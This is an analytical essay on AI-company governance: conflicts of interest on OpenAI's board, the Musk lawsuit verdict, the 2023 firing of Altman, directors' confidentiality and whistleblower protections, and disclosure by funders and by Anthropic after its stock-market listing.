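That was a weak safeguard, because a director with a conflict of interest is badly placed to judge how serious it is. The same board had handled another conflict more carefully. When it considered buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company, Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interests in the company and did not vote, according to Zilis. The board could have asked Zilis to leave discussions about Musk, his companies or the recruitment of OpenAI's staff. Coverage of the trial does not mention any such limits.

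### Why she resigned

By early 2023 Musk was building a competitor, xAI, and recruiting from OpenAI. In February Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign from OpenAI's board because Musk's "effort has become well known". She added that nothing can be done "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort". She was sorry to leave because the seat had let her keep contributing while she raised children.

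Her wording suggests that she resigned because other people had found out about xAI, not because she had just learned of it. OpenAI alleged that she knew about Musk's plans while she was still a director, before they were public. If so, part of the problem was that information about Musk's plans did not reach OpenAI. Its board would have wanted to know that a former donor was about to compete for its researchers, but Zilis worked for Musk and may have felt bound to keep his plans private. A director in that position cannot serve both sides and should resign as soon as she learns of the plan. It is not clear how long Zilis knew before she left.

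### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk had filed it in August 2024. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rejects Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the suit was too late if he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts before August 2021.

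OpenAI had a strong reason to emphasize everything Musk had heard from Zilis, because the messages made him look like a rival with a source inside the organisation and supported the argument that he had known about the for-profit for years. Musk had an incentive to present himself as a donor from whom OpenAI had withheld information. The jury could find that Musk had sued too late without believing that Zilis was an informant, because he had also learned a great deal from Altman's emails and the public announcement in 2019.

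The jury did not rule on Zilis's conduct. She was not a defendant, and the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). OpenAI had also argued that Musk should lose because he had acted unfairly himself, by hiring away its employees to create a rival. Of the issues in the case, that defence was the closest to the purpose of the 2018 messages, but the jurors never reached it, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. Musk said he would appeal. If he won a new trial, a jury might have to consider that defence, but it would still be judging Musk's behaviour and not whether Zilis had broken her duties as a director.

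The judge's January order may matter more to other donors than the verdict does. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue over his gifts because he had made them through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which owned the money before OpenAI received it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, and ruled that a donor who gives for a specific charitable purpose can sue to enforce it. She left open whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, and the jury never decided that question. A funder that puts its conditions in writing would avoid a dispute over whether they existed, and would depend less on a friend inside the organisation to learn whether its money was serving the agreed purpose.

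### What OpenAI and Musk could have agreed

When Musk left the board in February 2018, he and OpenAI needed a clear agreement about what he would still be told. He was still paying OpenAI's rent and had offered to advise, so he could reasonably expect some news. But he had also told the staff that Tesla would be competing for engineers. OpenAI could have named one person to send him a written report every few months, covering its finances and plans but not its unpublished research or individual employees. Instead, Altman told him some things and Zilis told him others, and it became hard to tell which messages OpenAI had approved.

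Musk might not have learned the truth from a written report. Brockman's notes suggest that in 2017 the founders were not telling him everything about their intentions, and they could have been just as selective in a report they wrote. He could have asked for the right to question the whole board, or for an independent auditor to confirm how OpenAI was using his gifts.

In 2020, before putting Musk's employee Zilis on its board, OpenAI could also have asked her to promise in writing not to share board information with him. It could have asked Musk, as her employer, to accept that promise. As a donor without shares, he had little legal claim to the information. The agreement could have required her to report any new personal or financial tie to him within days, and to leave the board if he began building a rival to OpenAI.

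In 2021, when OpenAI could still have replaced Zilis quietly, these terms would have forced her to choose between honoring Musk's wish for secrecy and keeping her board seat. They would not have stopped a director determined to leak.

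## What a director may tell the public

A director who learns that an AI company has skipped a safety test is usually not allowed to tell a journalist or a grantmaker. This restriction is easy to defend at an ordinary company, but harder when the director's role is to serve the public, as it was for the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and as most funder-directors would say theirs is.

### Why boards keep their discussions private

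Directors speak more freely when they don't expect to be quoted. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Sutskever, a fellow director, testifying that Toner answered that it would be consistent. A nonprofit's directors serve its purpose rather than its survival, so someone on the board had to consider the question. But her remark reached the press within days and made her look reckless. A director who expects to be quoted will keep such thoughts from the rest of the board, and the board will make worse decisions.

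Boards also discuss plans they may never carry out. In the same few days, OpenAI's directors talked about merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, as Field and Lopatto reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). News of such talks can unsettle staff and customers before anyone has decided anything.

Board papers can contain trade secrets and security information. Leaking details of a new training method would help a competitor move faster, and leaking details of an unfixed security flaw would help a thief steal a model. Either leak could cause the kind of harm that a safety-minded director joined the board to prevent.

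A public accusation also creates legal risks. A chief executive may sue for defamation if the board calls him a liar and cannot prove it. If the board quotes its lawyers, it may lose the right to keep the rest of their advice private. OpenAI's directors had good reason to be careful, because Sutskever had sent them a memo with claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. He had heard the claims from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and testified that he had not checked them.

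### Why the public may deserve to know more

The public cannot sell shares in a nonprofit or vote against its directors, as unhappy shareholders can at a company. It relies on the state attorney general, who oversees thousands of charities and may not know that anything is wrong. If the directors say nothing, the people they are supposed to serve cannot tell whether the board is doing its job.

Directors' silence also helps the managers, who speak for the company every day. A company can cite its safety-minded directors as a reason to trust it, while those directors are not free to say publicly if the managers ignored them. Funders can add to this silence, as Open Philanthropy did by not publishing the results of its OpenAI grant.

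These arguments do not justify publishing everything. The public has little need to know about training methods or security flaws, but it has a much better claim to know whether a company kept its published safety promises, whether managers gave the board accurate information, and why the board dismissed a chief executive. The board as a whole should normally decide what to release, because a single director may be wrong about the facts or may be acting on a personal quarrel.

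Directors can discuss information that is already public, though they may lose their colleagues' trust. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI and praise Anthropic, while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point he supported removing her. Her critics did not accuse her of revealing board secrets.

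### What OpenAI's board said about firing Altman

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Altman, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). They were Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. In OpenAI's announcement the next day (2023), the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job. The board gave no examples and did not mention that executives had complained. On Sunday it issued a second statement about his "lack of transparency", again without examples.

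Other people offered their own explanations. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Within five days the New York Times described a board that had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should fill its empty seats. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that this was the first report he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation" (Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*).

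The directors had far more evidence than they released. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. The public first learned in March 2024, from the New York Times, that she had taken concerns to the board (Isaac, 2024).

A day later OpenAI released a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had hired the firm. Both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024).

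According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the old board had the authority to fire Altman and that its announcement had accurately described its reasons. But the firm also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The summary contains no examples of what Altman told the board or kept from it, so readers cannot judge whether the directors were right to stop trusting him. Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, later testified that this lack of public explanation concerned her most.

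### What the former directors said later

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley defended their decision in The Economist. They wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying" under Altman, and complained that employees, the press and the public could not read WilmerHale's report. Toner gave examples in a podcast interview released two days later. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript.

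Toner said the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said two executives had sent the board screenshots and spoken of "psychological abuse". Taylor replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to the subject, and repeated that the review had found no product safety concern behind the decision to remove Altman.

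Toner and Taylor can both be right. A board may have no evidence that a product is dangerous and still be unable to supervise safety, because it does not trust what the chief executive tells it. Taylor's answer was therefore accurate about the review but did not address Toner's complaint.

Former directors and executives said more under oath in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 and 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. McCauley said the board had doubted whether it could believe its chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and paid expert for Musk, testified that a board should not tolerate skipping a safety review on false grounds, even if the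 model turned out to be safe.

The testimony also exposed weaknesses in the directors' case. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, or looked at either man's personnel file. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo had covered the dispute about the safety board, but he admitted he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

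Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that Altman told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to the Daily Journal, he also doubted that the board had given its full reason for firing him, because it had asked him to come back the next morning.

| What the public learned | When | Time since the firing | What released it |
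|---|---|---|---|
| The board thought Altman was not candid | 17 November 2023 | None | The board's statement |
| The directors had been feuding for more than a year | November 2023 | Five days or less | Press reports |
| Murati had taken concerns to the board | March 2024 | Nearly four months | A press report |
| The board had acted without a full inquiry | March 2024 | Nearly four months | The summary of the review |
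| The board had not known in advance about ChatGPT's launch | May 2024 | Six months | Toner's interview |
| Sutskever's own account of his memo and his reasons | Autumn 2025 | About two years | His deposition |
| Toner's account of Murati's refusal to support the decision in public | May 2026 | Two and a half years | The trial |

The public learned 18 months after ChatGPT's launch that the board had not known about it beforehand. The last two disclosures came from Musk's lawsuit and might have stayed private if he had settled.

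### Whether silence weakened the board

Before the vote, the directors kept quiet because they feared Altman would stop them. Toner said they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. The directors' fear of being stopped was reasonable, because Altman could have blocked the dismissal by changing one director's mind.

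But secrecy also made it hard to check the evidence. Sutskever did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose supposed opinion was central to the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. A few interviews might have strengthened the case or shown that part of it was wrong, although each would have made a leak more likely.

After the vote, the directors had a different reason to stay silent. They wanted to protect the people who had confided in them. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that they felt they could not reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. Toner has said that employees were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics.

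Murati could have solved this problem by speaking for herself, but she wanted the board to justify its decision first, while the board was waiting for her to explain. She then became the first to sign the employees' letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Toner testified that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that staff would follow her lead. Murati complained in her own testimony that the board "wasn't transparent" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

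More openness might not have saved the board's decision. Sutskever and Murati knew most of the evidence but still signed the letter. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Toner, staff believed that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and some were about to make a lot of money from a share sale. Proof that Altman had misled the board would not have removed either concern.

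Still, the board could have told staff on the first day that Altman had not warned it about ChatGPT or disclosed his ownership of the startup fund. Neither fact would have exposed Murati or a trade secret, and Toner described both publicly six months later. They would at least have given undecided employees something to weigh against the rumors. A board planning to dismiss a chief executive should write its explanation before the vote and ask its sources what it may reveal.

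### Board statements and resignations

The safest way for a director to speak publicly is with the board's approval. A majority can authorize a statement, and the board can decide in advance to publish certain facts, such as whether the company followed its safety policy before each release. A director who loses the vote usually has no right to publish their objection. A board observer needs whatever permission their contract requires.

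A director can also resign and give a general reason, such as "I disagree with the company's approach to safety", without disclosing confidential information. Saying "The managers hid a failed test from us in March" would disclose it, and leaving the board does not make that lawful. Many useful statements fall between these two, so a director should take legal advice before publishing one. Listed companies must file some directors' resignation letters publicly, but private companies and nonprofits generally need not. An observer can make a similar statement on leaving if the contract allows it.

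A director can resign in protest only once. Resigning is most useful when a general statement will alarm people who can investigate further, such as legislators or large customers.

### Testimony

A valid subpoena or court order generally overrides a director's duty of confidentiality and an observer's contractual one, but it does not override legal privilege. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to answer questions about what he had learned from his lawyers, and separately told him not to say what his OpenAI shares were worth.

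Testimony may also stay secret for a long time. Sutskever's lawyers had marked his deposition highly confidential. In January 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) described thousands of pages of evidence that had been unsealed by then. A director who wants to testify has to wait for someone to sue or investigate, and then for a judge to let the public see the testimony.

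A request from Congress gives a director less protection than a subpoena. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest, and for documents about its audit committee going back to 2015. The company could choose to cooperate, but a director who answered such a letter by sending board papers without the company's consent could be breaching confidentiality.

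### Reports to regulators

Many whistleblower laws protect employees but not outside directors. The anonymous hotline that OpenAI created after the WilmerHale review is similarly for employees and contractors. Lawmakers and companies tend to assume that directors will receive complaints and have the power to act on them, but a single director in the minority may have very little power.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, follows this pattern. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for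 reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

An outside director or observer is not an employee and does not get this protection. Someone like Sutskever, who was both a director and a senior scientist, might qualify as a scientist. SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Developers must share the reports and their responses with directors at least every quarter, but not with any director accused in a report. A funder-director might therefore learn about a skipped test without relying on the chief executive, but would have no new right to tell the public.

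US securities rules give directors more freedom. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede "an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. That wording covers directors and observers, and the SEC has applied the rule to both private and listed companies. If a director contacts SEC staff, the rule explicitly lets the staff talk to the director without first asking the company's lawyers.

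The information must concern securities law, which covers misleading investors but not recklessness as such. A director who knows that a company has falsely told investors it runs a safety test could have a good reason to contact the SEC, but a director who only thinks the test is too easy probably would not.

The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Directors face extra conditions if they learned of the misconduct from someone else's report or through the company's compliance system. They can often qualify by first telling the audit committee or chief legal officer and waiting 120 days. But the main federal laws against retaliation apply to employment, so a director who loses a board seat for going to the SEC may have no claim under them.

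Another US law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects any individual, including a director or observer, who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It gives immunity only under trade-secret law, and does not allow anyone to give the secret to a newspaper or a funder.

A nonprofit's director can also go to the state attorney general, which fits the director's loyalty to the mission better than leaking does. California law lets directors of the state's public benefit nonprofits sue over a breach of charitable trust, but this less clearly helps directors of a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, such as OpenAI's nonprofit.

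The European Union's Whistleblower Directive offers the broadest protection, covering people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. These include shareholders and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members". A board observer does not clearly belong to such a body, but might qualify as a shareholder or under the directive's open-ended reference to people who get information through work.

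Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A director can report a suspected breach to the European Commission's AI Office, which runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive protects the director from liability for breaking confidentiality if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

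The EU Whistleblower Directive can protect a director who goes to the press. Normally the director must first report to the authorities, and may go public only if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or up to six in some cases. The director may go public sooner if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. No comparable US law gives outside directors of AI companies this protection.

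For a director of an American company, however, the protection is uncertain. The directive takes effect through each member state's laws. If OpenAI or Anthropic sued a director in Delaware for breach of fiduciary duty, the judge might not accept European law as a defence. A director living and working in the EU would be in a stronger position.

| Route | Outside directors | Observers | Who receives the information |
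|---|---|---|---|
| Board-approved statement | Yes, by majority vote | With the company's consent | The public |
| Resignation with reasons | Yes, without confidential details | If the contract allows it | The public |
| Subpoena or court order | Yes | Yes | The court or investigator, and the public if unsealed |
| SB 53 | No, unless also a covered employee | No, unless also a covered employee | State or federal authorities, or people inside the company |
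| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Yes | The SEC |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes | Yes | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for breaches of covered EU law | Unclear | The company, authorities or, under conditions, the public |

### Non-disparagement agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize a company. It can be stricter than an NDA, because it may forbid a former employee from expressing a negative opinion based entirely on public facts.

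In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other.

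In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar clauses. He said Anthropic would stop using the clauses and not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic then committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses in ways that would discourage current or former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. The commitment did not mention directors or observers.

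OpenAI's outside directors were probably not bound by its employee agreements, since they were not employees and held no shares that the company could threaten to take away. Toner and McCauley may have signed separate agreements when they left the board, but none has become public. Toner's harsh criticism of Altman in May 2024 suggests that she was free to give her opinion, though she still felt unable to share every example. Sutskever was more exposed to the employee agreements because he was also an employee with valuable shares.

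Before joining an AI company's board, a philanthropic funder can refuse to sign any non-disparagement clause and ask for written permission to say publicly if they resign over safety. A company that wants credit for having such a director should find it hard to reject these terms.

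## What funders and companies disclose

Directors of AI companies can rarely speak freely, so outsiders rely mostly on what funders and companies publish. Funders publish a lot about their grants but little about how they handle conflicts of interest. Anthropic largely chose what to reveal about its board until 2026, when it listed on the stock market and became subject to much stricter rules.

### What funders publish about their grants

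US tax law sets the minimum that funders must disclose. A private foundation must file a public return each year listing the grants it paid, the shares it owned and its large donors. A public charity also files a public return, but it can keep its donors' names private. An investment company such as Good Ventures LLC files no public return. These rules don't require a funder to give its reasons for a grant, beyond a few words about the purpose.

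Open Philanthropy believed that donors should share their reasoning, results and mistakes so that others could learn from them, and until September 2016 it wrote in depth about most of its grants. It made occasional exceptions to save staff time, or because a grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy wanted to share. It hoped to be able to make such exceptions "without it standing out as extremely unusual". It then announced that detailed accounts would no longer be the default.

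The move to shorter public accounts of grants is understandable, because writing clearly about a grant takes a lot of time. But once short accounts are normal, readers cannot tell whether one is short because the grantmaker was busy or because the grantee objected to a fuller one.

The OpenAI grant came six months later. Open Philanthropy said it wrote about the grant largely because of its size and unusual structure, so it might have written only a paragraph about a smaller grant that came with a board seat.

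Even in this long account, readers had to work out how personal ties might have affected the decision. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Only in a separate section near the end did it disclose that two of those advisers worked at OpenAI and were Karnofsky's housemates. It did not explain how much those two had influenced the choice. The disclosure would have been more useful next to the statement about the advisers' views.

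OpenAI's staff also reviewed the account before publication. A review lets a grantee correct errors and protect trade secrets, but the grantee can also ask for softer wording. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing the review, but it did not describe what OpenAI had asked to change, so the lack of criticism in the published text is weak evidence that the funder had none. A funder could limit such reviews to facts and confidential details, and add a note if it removed anything else.

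The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for Tallinn, publishes much less reasoning but more systematic data. It lists the donor, amount and recipient of each grant it recommends, and briefly describes the grant's purpose. It expected its main round for 2026 to distribute $63.64 million, and Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor for many of the grants.

The list gives some evidence that early investors in Anthropic will fund at least some critics whose work could hurt the company. In the 2026 round, the two donors' grants included about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Tallinn was also due to give $807,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

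The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants leaves out failed applications, and the fund gives failed applicants no feedback, so outsiders cannot check whether it rejects Anthropic's critics more often than other applicants. The fund also generally does not track what its grantees do after they receive the money.

### How funders handle their staff's conflicts

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of its internal rules. Each grantmaker keeps a list of people and financial interests that could affect their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers and mentors. Coefficient's lawyers review it and recommend what to do. The grantmaker may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant, or Coefficient may bring in an independent reviewer or ask the grantmaker to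 recuse themselves.

An earlier version of the rules sounds slightly firmer, because Open Philanthropy's lawyers drew up a "material conflicts" list that required the grantmaker to take certain steps, whereas Coefficient's lawyers recommend measures. The difference may be small in practice, because grantmakers must still make sure their managers know about the conflict and any required steps.

These rules could improve decisions inside Coefficient, but they do little for outsiders because Coefficient does not promise to publish the lists, the remedies or the recusals. The rules also cover only the private interests of staff, not shares owned by the donors whose money they give away. A grantmaker with no personal ties to Anthropic would have nothing to declare, even if the main donor owned billions of dollars of Anthropic stock.

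Coefficient also forbids its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list or using important nonpublic information to trade. These rules matter more now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares. In its public summary, Coefficient does not say which companies are on the list or whether a grantmaker who already owns shares in an AI company has to sell them.

Coefficient now generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with their work. It suggests that they become observers or give detailed feedback instead. OpenAI was a nonprofit and a grantee when Karnofsky joined its board in 2017, so these rules would have discouraged that arrangement, which Open Philanthropy itself proposed.

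Coefficient's published rules do not clearly cover a seat like Muehlhauser's, because they mention only nonprofit boards and Anthropic is a company. Coefficient's reasons for the rules apply at least as strongly to companies, whose secrets are often worth more. It should extend the rules to company boards or explain why those boards are different.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a changing group of outside assessors recommends grants. According to one past assessor, those with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or recommend money for it. The assessor thought this mattered less than it might seem, because funding depended on whoever was keenest on an applicant rather than on a vote, so another assessor could often recommend the grant instead. The published list of grants does not show who was recused.

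### Recusals and confidentiality agreements

Neither Open Philanthropy's account of the OpenAI grant nor Coefficient's conflict policy mentions a confidentiality agreement with any AI company or reports a particular recusal. Readers therefore cannot tell what Karnofsky was allowed to share with his colleagues, or which grants Muehlhauser stayed out of while he was on Anthropic's board.

GiveWell, a global health funder that Karnofsky co-founded, has been more open about a conflict that involves Anthropic. It recommends grants to charities that save or improve lives at low cost, and Daniela Amodei is on its board. In February 2025, two members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust led charities that had received GiveWell grants: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action. Amodei could therefore influence grants to the charities of two people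 who helped to choose Anthropic's directors.

GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) describes these connections and reports that Amodei recuses herself from the GiveWell board's decisions about Shah, Bahl and their organisations. GiveWell lists three grants to the Clinton Health Access Initiative between 2022 and 2024, totalling $32.1 million. It also discloses much smaller matters, such as a former employee who rented an apartment from a member of a grantee's board.

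GiveWell does not report how often Amodei has left the room, or whether anyone checks. But because she stays out of every decision about these people, her absence from a particular meeting reveals nothing about Anthropic. A funder with an employee on an AI company's board could publish a similar note without revealing a trade secret. The note could list the subjects the employee stays out of and state whether the funder has signed a confidentiality agreement, whether it may receive board information, and when the restrictions end.

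### Advice for charities

General guidance for charities relies more on disclosure and recusal than on keeping funders' employees off grantees' boards. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, offers charities a sample conflict-of-interest policy that requires directors to tell the board if they own part of, or are paid by, an organisation the charity is dealing with. Under this policy, a foundation employee on a grantee's board would have to declare their salary when the board discussed the foundation's grant. They could make a presentation, but would then leave while the other directors debated and voted. The minutes would record the conflict and what the board did about it.

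The sample policy is voluntary and covers only financial interests. The Charity Commission for England and Wales also warns about conflicts of loyalty, including a trustee's loyalty to the body that appointed them. That category fits a funder-director much better. Karnofsky's salary from Open Philanthropy did not depend on how he voted at OpenAI, but he cared about Open Philanthropy's plans as well as OpenAI's.

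Under both sets of guidance, the charity keeps a written record but does not have to publish the minutes. American nonprofits must state on their tax returns whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy and whether directors have to declare their conflicts every year, but the conflicts themselves can stay private. Coefficient is stricter than this guidance about who should join a board, and GiveWell is more open about recusals. A funder with a seat on an AI company's board would do well to adopt both practices.

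### How departures from Anthropic became known

As a private company, Anthropic did not have to announce Muehlhauser's departure from its board in May 2024. It reported the departure in one sentence of its announcement that Kreps was joining the board, and Daniela Amodei thanked Muehlhauser later in the text. Anthropic did not say which seat he had held or who would choose his successor, so outsiders had to work this out from press reports. OpenAI had disclosed even less about Karnofsky's exit in 2021.

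Public records can fill some of these gaps, but slowly. Delaware requires its companies to name their directors in a yearly report to the state, and outsiders can generally order a copy. American nonprofits list their directors on their tax returns, which may come out almost a year after the period they cover. These records can show that someone was a director, but not why the person left.

Trustees are even harder to track, because a private trust files no such list. Christiano left the Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2024, but this became public only in late May, when he confirmed it by email to TIME. The magazine's article named Matheny as one of the original trustees and did not mention that he had left. One forum user studying the trust concluded that the other four trustees were still in place, then had to correct this, at least five months after Matheny's departure.

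The delay mattered because the trust was about to gain the power to choose most of the board. Anthropic's announcement about Kreps quoted Shah, the trust's chair, but did not mention that two of the trust's five seats were empty. Those seats had belonged to its specialists in AI safety and policy, so readers who trusted Anthropic because such people helped oversee it were relying on old information.

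Both men had respectable reasons for leaving, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a quarrel. It could have made a short announcement of each departure. The forum user asked Anthropic to commit to announcing important changes to the trust promptly, and either to publish the trust agreement or to let an independent person read it.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Karnofsky told readers that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owned significant equity in Anthropic, but wrote that he did not plan to give the amount and did not think readers needed it. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing on 26 October 2026 that she had 241,408,940 shares, including options and stock units that were about to vest, Lichtenberg reported.

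The filing contains Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to people who may buy its shares. Directors can be personally liable for false statements in it, which makes it more dependable than a press release. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares, and it must now give its new shareholders regular reports and prompt notices of important events.

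One of the new rules covers related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and people close to it. A listed company must describe any such deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, an owner of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. Karnofsky is married to a director, so his job at Anthropic falls under this rule if he earns more than $120,000. Anthropic did not announce his appointment in 2025, but a listed company would have to report such a job and roughly what it pays.

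The rule also covers people who share a director's household. If OpenAI had been a listed company in 2017, it might have had to report the salaries of the researchers who lived with Karnofsky. The rule does not cover friends who live elsewhere, and it does not require a company to report a deal with a foundation just because one of the company's directors is on the foundation's board.

A listed company must also disclose any arrangement with another person or organisation under which it selected a director, and name the other party. Such a disclosure would have settled one of the main uncertainties about Muehlhauser, which was whether Tallinn or Open Philanthropy had a right to fill his seat.

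A company has four business days to announce a director's resignation, and usually does not have to give a reason. But if the director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and a senior executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also publish any letter the director wrote about it and give the director a chance to reply to the company's account.

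This helps a director who resigns over safety only if they make the reason clear. If they tell colleagues they need more time for another job, the company will announce the resignation in one line. A director who wants the public to know the reason should tell a senior executive in writing that they are resigning because of a disagreement over safety. They should assume the letter will become public, and leave out trade secrets and legal advice.

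The resignation rule covers directors and certain executives, but not trustees. If another trustee left the Long-Term Benefit Trust as Matheny did, Anthropic would have to announce it only if silence would mislead investors or some other rule applied. This is a serious gap because the trustees choose most of the company's board. Anthropic could close it by promising to announce every change of trustee within the four days the rule allows.

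### Directors, trustees and early investors in the prospectus

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees are meant to be independent and "financially disinterested", and to know about fields such as AI safety and public policy. The wording rules out a financial stake, but not friendships or shared work. GiveWell's disclosures are more informative than this phrase about Shah's connection with Daniela Amodei through GiveWell.

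The filing named the trustees and showed that one seat was empty. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed them as Shah, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remained.

Anthropic also filed the trust agreement, more than two years after the forum user asked to see it. Rijo reported that it was one of 33 exhibits, which also covered directors' pay, the company's promises to cover certain people's legal costs, and its matching of employees' donations. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. The rules allow this for terms, such as the price of computing equipment, that a company treats as private and that are not important to investors.

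The listing revealed much less about the people who had backed Anthropic for charitable reasons. A company must list the holdings of its directors and top executives, and of anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of its stock after the offering and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Most other investors' stakes are far too small to appear. At the offer price, 5% of the whole company was worth about $75 billion. The threshold for a single class of shares is lower, but still tens of billions of dollars.

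Moskovitz's former stake was less than 1% of Anthropic even before the company issued more shares. He is not a director, and the rules do not require companies to list former board observers. Tallinn is not a director either, and his holding is probably below the disclosure threshold too. Either investor could therefore have made billions of dollars from Anthropic without appearing in the ownership table. A shareholder who sells as part of the offering has to be named, but one who sells later on the stock market usually does not.

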